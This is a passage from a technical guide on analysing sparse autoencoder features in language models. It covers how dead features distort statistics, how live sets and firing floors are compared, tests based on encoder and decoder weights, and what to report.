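Four-fifths of the TopK columns are dead, so the TopK median mostly describes dead features, and the similar medians don't show that the two sets of live features are about equally spread out. The TopK median is not far from the value of about 0.07 that random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give. If the live columns are the more crowded ones, the 90th percentile of the whole TopK dictionary is roughly the median of its live features, while for the new method it is about the 84th percentile of the live features. Comparing only live features would then widen the gap and strengthen the paper's case that TopK crowds its active features together.

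### Overlap between live sets

Researchers also compare live sets, for example to see whether two tasks use the same features. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, did this for an SAE trained on the vectors that one model sends to another in place of text. Only 50 of its 4,096 features ever fired. Across nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and programming, the sets of active features had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.906 and a minimum of 0.878.

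That looks like strong evidence of a shared vocabulary, but 50 features leave little room for disagreement. Suppose each task used a random selection of s of the 50. Two such selections share s²/50 features on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about

s / (100 − s)

For s = 47 this is 0.89, and for s = 48 it is 0.92. Random selections that each leave out two or three features would therefore overlap about as much as the real ones did. (Some of the published values, such as 0.901, cannot be a ratio of two whole numbers when at most 50 features are involved. They are probably averages over several comparisons, so the calculation is only a rough guide.)

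The firing rates explain the saturation. The SAE has k = 16, so if the 16 features that fire on each token all come from the same set of 50, each of the 50 fires on 32% of tokens on average. A task with thousands of tokens will activate nearly all of them, whatever its subject. Wu and Zhu warn of this themselves and ask for comparisons with random sets of the same size and for measures that account for firing frequency. Comparing firing rates would be more revealing, because two tasks can use the same 50 features in very different proportions.

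Unequal sample sizes may also distort the overlap. The lowest overlap is between a set of competition problems with 90 messages and a set of school problems with 1,800, and a small sample can miss features. But a second competition set, also with 90 messages, overlapped with most other tasks about as much as the large sets did, so sample size can't fully explain the low overlap.

Dead features would distort a simpler measure, the share of all 4,096 features with the same label in two tasks, even more. That share could never fall below 98.8%, because 4,046 of the features are silent in both tasks. The Jaccard index at least ignores features absent from both sets.

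Dictionary size is also a poor guide to the number of live features. When Wu and Zhu trained versions with 64 to 4,096 features, the number that fired stayed between 48 and 50, while the dead share rose from 25% to 98.8%. A report should therefore give the number of live features as well as their share. Wu and Zhu leave open why so few features fire. The inputs may vary in few directions or be repetitive, or training may have collapsed.

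### Weighting features by energy

A floor treats a feature with 99 firings as worthless and one with 100 as equal to the busiest feature in the dictionary. Weighting avoids that jump. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* weights each feature by its activation energy, which for decoder directions of length one is

w_j = E[z_j²]

This equals the firing rate times the average squared code value when the feature fires. Dead features get a weight of zero without any floor. Three made-up features show how far the two approaches can differ:

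| Feature | Firing rate | Average squared code when firing | Energy | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4 | 0.4 | no |
| B | 1% | 9 | 0.09 | yes |
| C | 2 in a million | 100 | 0.0002 | yes |

On a million tokens, a floor of one firing would normally keep all three features, 67% of which are stable. A floor of 100 firings removes C and lowers the stable share to 50%. Weighted by energy, the stable share is 18%, because A supplies most of the energy. All three figures are correct, but the first two describe the SAE's list of features and the last describes its output.

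The same paper compares pairs of SAEs by optimal transport. The method spreads each feature's weight over the features of the other SAE as cheaply as it can, where a pair is cheap if the two features fire together. In one experiment with SAEs of 64 features, the average cost was higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. With energy weights the difference was 15 standard errors from zero, and with equal weights it was 1.5. Every feature fired in at least 435 of the 768 documents on each topic, so no reasonable floor would have removed any of them. The weighting alone changed the result. (The two versions measure different quantities, so the larger number doesn't make energy weighting the better test.)

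Energy weights also depend on the corpus. In a repeat of this experiment, 64% of the difference between topics came from changes in the weights, and 36% came from changes to which features fired together.

The main drawback of a weighted average is that rare features contribute almost nothing to it, and those may be the features on which training runs disagree. In larger SAEs for three language models, the strongest features, which together held half the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost, while the weakest, which held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. Per unit of energy, the weakest features had at least 4.8 times the transport cost of the strongest. A single weighted score would hide this difference, so splitting the score by energy group, as the paper does, is useful.

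Energy weighting still requires a live set. The paper's confidence intervals assume that every retained feature has positive energy, and its measure of firing together divides by the energy of both features, which is zero for a dead feature. Energy weighting works best as a second result alongside the live-only one.

### What a high floor selects

Raising the floor removes the rarer features, which can change the statistics because rare and frequent features can differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, identical except for their starting weights. Features that reappeared in nearly every run fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that reappeared in almost none. A higher floor would therefore tend to raise the share of stable features without any change to the SAE.

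If a high floor removes many unstable features, the remaining features will also look more conceptual than the whole dictionary does. Unstable features responded more often than stable ones to spelling, capital letters and punctuation. When a language model wrote explanations for the features, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

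The size of this effect varies between SAEs. Lim and colleagues measured how well firing rate alone separates stable from unstable features among those above their floor of 100 firings. On Pythia-70m at k = 64, a stable feature fired more often than an unstable one about 61% of the time. On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, firing rate did no better than chance, which seems to conflict with the result for layer 7. This could be because a few very frequent features can raise an average without affecting a ranking, because the floor had already removed the rarest features, or because the two studies used different layers, dictionary sizes and definitions of stability. The direction of the selection effect therefore needs to be measured for each SAE.

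Reporting the statistic at several floors makes the effect visible. This made-up dictionary has 10,000 features, and stability rises with the number of firings:

| Floor | Features kept | Stable features kept | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10,000 | 5,200 | 52% |
| 1 firing | 9,000 | 5,200 | 58% |
| 10 firings | 8,000 | 5,000 | 63% |
| 100 firings | 6,000 | 4,200 | 70% |
| 1,000 firings | 3,000 | 2,400 | 80% |

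Moving from no floor to a floor of one firing removes only silent features. Every later step also removes features that the SAE uses, and the last two discard 2,600 stable features even though the stable share rises. A sensible minimum is to report the statistic at floors of 1, 10 and 100 firings, with the number of features kept at each. If the statistic barely changes between them, the choice of floor doesn't matter much for that result.

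If it does move, the analyst can sort the live features into bands by firing rate and compute the statistic in each band. This is particularly useful for comparing two SAEs, because the same floor can leave them with very different mixtures of rare and frequent features. Comparing within bands removes most of that difference. For statistics that depend on other columns, such as crowding, the neighbours should still come from the whole live set, since a single band would leave out many of the directions in use.

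## Weighing the cost of matched data against weights-only checks

Checking only the decoder weights takes little compute, and anyone with the same file gets the same number, but the result describes only the matrix. Running the SAE on matched data shows how it uses that matrix, though the result applies only to that SAE, corpus and firing rule.

Collecting matched data often takes only modest compute. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so running ten million tokens through a model with 2 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10^16 operations. At a sustained 10^14 operations per second, this takes about seven minutes. A model with 70 billion parameters would take about four hours. One run can serve the SAEs at every layer. Setting up the run usually takes more effort, because each SAE release has its own hook point, scaling and excluded tokens.

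### The best case for each kind of result

Decoder-only work is most useful for comparing many releases. Borobia and colleagues analyzed 40 matrices with 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85 features per dimension. They published a cryptographic hash of every third-party dictionary, so readers can check that they have the same file before repeating the calculation. A study of sets of live features on that scale would need separately matched activation data for every release, including some whose training text is not public.

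Decoder cosines can also track activation data well. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. It uses decoder cosine instead of the similarity between code values because decoder cosine takes less compute and reflects a feature's effect on the reconstruction. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the two measures agreed with an R² of 0.87. That check needed activations, though, and covered two small dictionaries. Individual pairs can also depart from the trend, as Zhang and Wang found with their pronoun features.

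Zhang and Wang still prefer decoder cosine to encoder cosine as a measure of redundancy. Two features with different encoder rows can write nearly the same direction. In an optimal SAE, however, two features with different decoder directions can't have identical encoders, because they would always fire together and a single feature could replace both. This is a good reason to compare decoder directions, but it doesn't show that both features ever activate.

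Near-duplicate features show how a weights-only check can mislead. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looks for features whose nearest neighbour in the decoder has a cosine above 0.97. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 of them. From the decoder alone, they look like concepts the SAE learned twice. But in the one SAE the paper examined further, which had about 262,000 features, the nearest neighbour of each was dead on more than 250 million tokens, so the features were not redundant in use.

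The choice therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Do two releases contain the same directions? | Decoder matrices |
| What does raising feature j add to the activation vector? | Decoder direction of j |
| Are the directions in a file spread more evenly than those in another file? | Decoder matrices |
| Are the directions that an SAE uses spread evenly? | Decoder matrix and live set |
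| How many features does the SAE use on medical text? | Matched data from medical text |
| Does feature j detect a concept? | Matched data with and without the concept |
| Do two features interfere in practice? | Decoder directions and joint firings |

### Encoder–decoder cosine as a test for dead features

Some researchers try to find dead features without activation data by comparing each feature's encoder row with its decoder direction. The result depends heavily on how the autoencoder was initialized.

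Many recipes, including that of Gao and colleagues, use tied initialization, which starts each encoder row as a copy of its decoder direction. Every feature therefore starts with a cosine of 1 between the two. A live feature's encoder row then usually turns away from its decoder direction as training reduces its response to other features. In the earlier example, the encoder row (1, −0.75) has a cosine of 0.8 with v_1 = (1, 0). Simon and colleagues point out that a dead feature's encoder weights receive no gradient. Its decoder direction receives none either, so its cosine stays near 1.

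Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) used this as a test in *Tokenized SAEs*. Their SAEs add a stored vector for each token to the reconstruction, so that features don't have to memorize common tokens. The cosines in their SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small had a separate peak near 0.9, and the features in that peak never activated above 3. The peak is presumably below 1 because these features changed a little before they stopped firing, or because they still fire occasionally.

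They made four checks on the high-cosine features:

- Nearly all had a cosine below 0.2 with every feature in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2.
- Nearly all had a highest activation below 3.
- Nearly all were rarely among the 30 highest-scoring features, where "rarely" means less than 1–10% of the time.
- Their activations were often hard to interpret when the researchers read through them.

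These checks support the claim that the features are weak, but not that they are dead in the sense used here, since a feature with an activation of 2 still fires. The third check is also loose. The paper's main SAEs keep 30 of 12,288 features on each token, so an average feature fires on 0.24% of tokens. A feature that ranked in the top 30 on 1% of tokens would fire about four times as often as average.

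The test also doesn't carry over to other SAEs. Zhang and Wang report angles of 24° to 50° between encoder rows and decoder directions (cosines of about 0.91 to 0.64) and consider this mismatch natural. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the average cosine is about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. It is much lower in Llama Scope. A cut-off of 0.85 taken from a GPT-2 SAE would probably flag many working features in Gemma Scope.

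Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, interpret the same number in the opposite way, calling a feature alive if its encoder–decoder cosine exceeds 0.1. They train with a penalty on squared weights. When a feature stops firing, the penalty keeps shrinking its encoder row and nothing counteracts it, so the row can reach zero. The cosine is then undefined, and in practice it counts as 0.

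So a dead feature can have almost any cosine, depending on its history:

| History of a feature that never fires | Encoder–decoder cosine |
|---|---|
| Tied start, no later training | near 1 |
| Independent random starts, no later training | near 0 |
| Resampled with a matching encoder row, still silent | near 1 |
| Weight penalty shrinks the encoder row to zero | undefined, counted as 0 |
| Auxiliary loss trains it while it is silent | no fixed value |

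Jedryszek and Crook's language-model SAEs combine a tied start with the weight penalty, while their baseline SAEs use only the tied start. Their rule can therefore detect collapsed features in the penalized SAEs, but it would count a baseline feature that never moved from its starting weights as alive. At k = 40, the rule labels 1,699 of the 16,384 penalized features and all 16,384 baseline features as alive.

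They support the rule by showing that the cosines form two well-separated groups, so the exact threshold hardly matters. This separation means that the groups differ, but not that the features in either group fire. They don't report firing counts. Their automated descriptions, which a second language model had to use to predict each feature's activations, provide some indirect evidence. All 300 sampled baseline features received a valid description. If a valid description requires firings, at most about 1% of the baseline features are dead, at 95% confidence. Only 185 of the 300 sampled penalized features received a valid description, although all 300 counted as alive under the rule.

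Those 115 features affect the paper's steering result. Among features with valid descriptions, steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials for the penalized SAE and 6.3% for the baseline. If the 115 features are live but obscure, counting them as failures is reasonable and lowers the penalized SAE's rate to 72 of 900 trials, or 8.0%. If they never fire, leaving them out is fairer. Counting their firings would show which rate to use.

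Dead columns also account for most of an apparent change in the decoder. Across all features at k = 40, the penalty lowered the average absolute cosine between decoder directions from 0.043 to 0.036. Among features that pass the cosine rule, it fell only from 0.043 to 0.042. Only about a tenth of the penalized features are alive, so 99% of the pairs in the full average include at least one dead feature. Random directions in 512 dimensions would average 0.035, so the 0.036 average comes mostly from columns that have stayed close to random. At k = 320, the surviving features averaged 0.028, compared with 0.035 for the baseline's, so the penalty seems to make surviving features more nearly perpendicular there, in addition to removing others.

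### A bound that can prove a feature dead

The encoder weights can prove that some features never fire, provided that the length of the inputs has a known limit. Suppose every centred input x − b has length at most R. The inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so

p_j(x) = w_j·(x − b) + offset_j ≤ R‖w_j‖ + offset_j

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, no permitted input can give feature j a positive pre-activation, so a ReLU feature can never fire. A JumpReLU feature can never fire if the right-hand side is at or below its learned threshold.

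Take R = 27.7 and an encoder row of length 0.1. The input can then add at most 2.77 to the offset:

- With an offset of −3, the largest possible score is −0.23, so the feature is certainly dead.
- With an offset of −2, the limit is 0.77, so the feature is undecided.

The undecided feature would fire on an input of full length whose cosine with the encoder row is above 2/2.77, or 0.72. The weights don't show whether the model ever produces such an input. In 768 dimensions, inputs of length 27.7 spread evenly over all directions would give this feature's score a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the feature would need a score 20 standard deviations above the average to fire. Real activations are far from evenly spread, so this calculation can't settle whether the feature is dead. But the example shows that the bound is cautious enough to miss many features that are dead in practice.

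The value 27.7 is the square root of 768, the width of GPT-2 small. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that layer normalization, which many models apply to a vector before each attention or feed-forward block, rescales it to length √d. RMSNorm, a simpler variant, does the same, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) explains. Both results hold before the model multiplies the entries by learned gains. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) includes the gains g and a learned bias β, which stretch and move the sphere on which the vectors lie. For an SAE that reads the normalized vector after these steps, the bound becomes

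p_j(x) ≤ √d ‖g ∘ w_j‖ + w_j·(β − b) + offset_j

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every term comes from published weights.

Most SAEs for the residual stream take vectors that haven't gone through this step, so √d is not a valid limit for them. He and colleagues scale the activations so that their average length is √d, but this doesn't help, because individual vectors can be much longer. An analyst can take R from the longest vector in a sample, but the proof then covers only inputs up to that length, and a few massive activations can make R too large to be useful. Gao and colleagues scale each vector to length one, which gives R = 1 + ‖b‖. But their TopK formula has no encoder offset, so the bound is R‖w_j‖, which is positive for every nonzero encoder row and can't prove that any of those features is dead.

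In a TopK SAE with offsets, the bound can identify some features that are dead-by-ReLU, but not those that are dead-by-TopK, because their scores are sometimes positive.

Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) use the same principle to compress neural networks in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*. They remove ReLU units that are stably inactive, meaning that the pre-activation is at or below zero for every valid input, so the network's output doesn't change. Their bounds are tighter because they use an optimization solver to search over the inputs that the earlier layers can produce. They tested this on small image classifiers, the largest with two layers of 800 units.

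They also point out that proving a unit inactive is harder than disproving it, which takes only one input that activates the unit. So they run the training data through the network first and use the solver only on the units that the data didn't settle. The same order works for an SAE. The analyst counts firings on whatever sample is available, then applies the norm bound to the silent features. A silent feature remains undecided unless the bound proves that it can't fire.

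### What weight-based descriptions can offer

Weights can also suggest what a feature would respond to and what it would do. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each feature with the model's own weights in four ways:

- They multiply the encoder row by the model's token embeddings, to find input tokens that would raise the feature's score.
- They multiply the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which converts activation vectors into scores for the next token, to find output tokens that the feature would promote.
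- They pass the decoder direction through the next layer's query weights, to see how the feature would change what a token attends to.
- They pass it through the key weights, to see how the feature would change the attention that a token receives.

A feature counts as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. An average of 24.0% of features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B are semantic by the output-token test. A language model given the token lists without the labels mostly agreed with the classification, but it was not given any activations.

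Liu and Deng also tested whether the predicted effects are real. At eight layers in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, they sampled up to 100 semantic features, ran the model on a prompt known to activate each one strongly, and set the feature to zero. The score of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder column of similar length changed that score by at most about 0.13. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

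This is good evidence that the decoder predicts what a feature does when it fires. But it covers only features with a known activating prompt, while the percentages cover the whole dictionary, with no check that each feature fires. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 29% of features were dead in some Gemma 2 SAEs. If 29% of a dictionary were dead and none of the dead features counted as semantic, a semantic share of 24% of all features would be 34% of the live ones.

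Dead features can also change the attention results for live ones. To find features that focus attention narrowly, Liu and Deng simulate a competition in which every feature in the dictionary is a possible target, so a dead feature can take attention that would otherwise go to a live one. They note that only a few hundred features might be active in a real run. Restricting the results to live features would mean repeating the competition without the dead ones.

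Setting a feature to zero tests only what the feature writes, so Liu and Deng leave the input-token projection, which predicts what activates it, untested. The projection also compares the feature with token embeddings without including the encoder's bias, so a feature can match a token perfectly and still never reach its activation threshold.

Running the model on the predicted inputs closes this gap. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did something similar with 1,850 features that seemed dead, which they sampled from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B using activation records from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. They used each feature's decoder direction to find the tokens it would promote or suppress. They then had a language model write 150 sentences likely to activate the feature, and built another 1,450 sequences from the tokens.

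These inputs activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. Only 12% of the successes came from the written sentences, while 73% came from inputs containing just the start token and one other token. Such inputs are rare in ordinary text, where most tokens have a long context before them, so many of the revived features may still be inactive on a normal corpus. But the experiment shows that decoder weights can suggest inputs worth trying. It doesn't settle whether the other 91% of MLP features are dead, because 1,600 short inputs are a small and unusual sample.

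### Choosing a method and reporting the result

An analyst with only the weights should limit the claims to the matrix, and should not use "live" or "alive" for the features that remain after a cosine filter. The report should give:

- the release, version and file hash, and the scaling of the decoder columns
- the statistic for the whole decoder, next to its value for a random matrix of the same shape
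- the starting weights and the method for reviving silent features, if the developers published them
- the number of features that the norm bound proves dead, with R and the reason that R is a valid limit
- the developers' figure for dead features, if there is one, and how much the statistic moves when that many columns are deleted in different ways
- a plain statement that the status of the other features is unknown

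A small sample, such as 100,000 tokens, adds reliable positive evidence. In the made-up dictionary of 16,384 features from the section on sample size, 14,362 features fired in the first 100,000 tokens. If the norm bound proved that 60 of the silent ones were dead, between 14,362 and 16,324 features would be capable of firing. That range may be narrow enough for a rough count, but it doesn't identify which of the 1,962 undecided features are dead. The report should add:

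- the model checkpoint, layer, hook point and preprocessing
- the firing rule, and the number of tokens and documents
- the mean number of active features and the reconstruction error, next to the published values
- the numbers of features that fired, that the bound proved dead, and that remain undecided
- the upper limit on an undecided feature's firing rate
- the statistic for the features that fired, and again with the undecided ones included

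The true value may not lie between the last two values, because removing columns can raise or lower some statistics, such as the leverage ratio R. If the two values differ enough to change the conclusion, the analyst needs a larger sample.

Full matched data are worth the effort whenever the conclusion concerns the features that an SAE uses. Besides the items above, the report should include:

- the corpus and the share of each domain, the context length and the excluded tokens
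- the floor, and the number of features never seen, seen but below the floor, and live
- the growth of the live set over the last tenfold increase in tokens
- the statistic for the whole decoder and for the live columns, with random deletions of the same size as a control
- the result at floors of 1, 10 and 100 firings, and under a slightly looser and a slightly stricter firing rule
- the largest score of each silent feature, and its distance from the cut-off
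- a file with each feature's firing count and document count, separately for each domain

With the file of counts, other researchers can apply a different floor or mixture of domains themselves.
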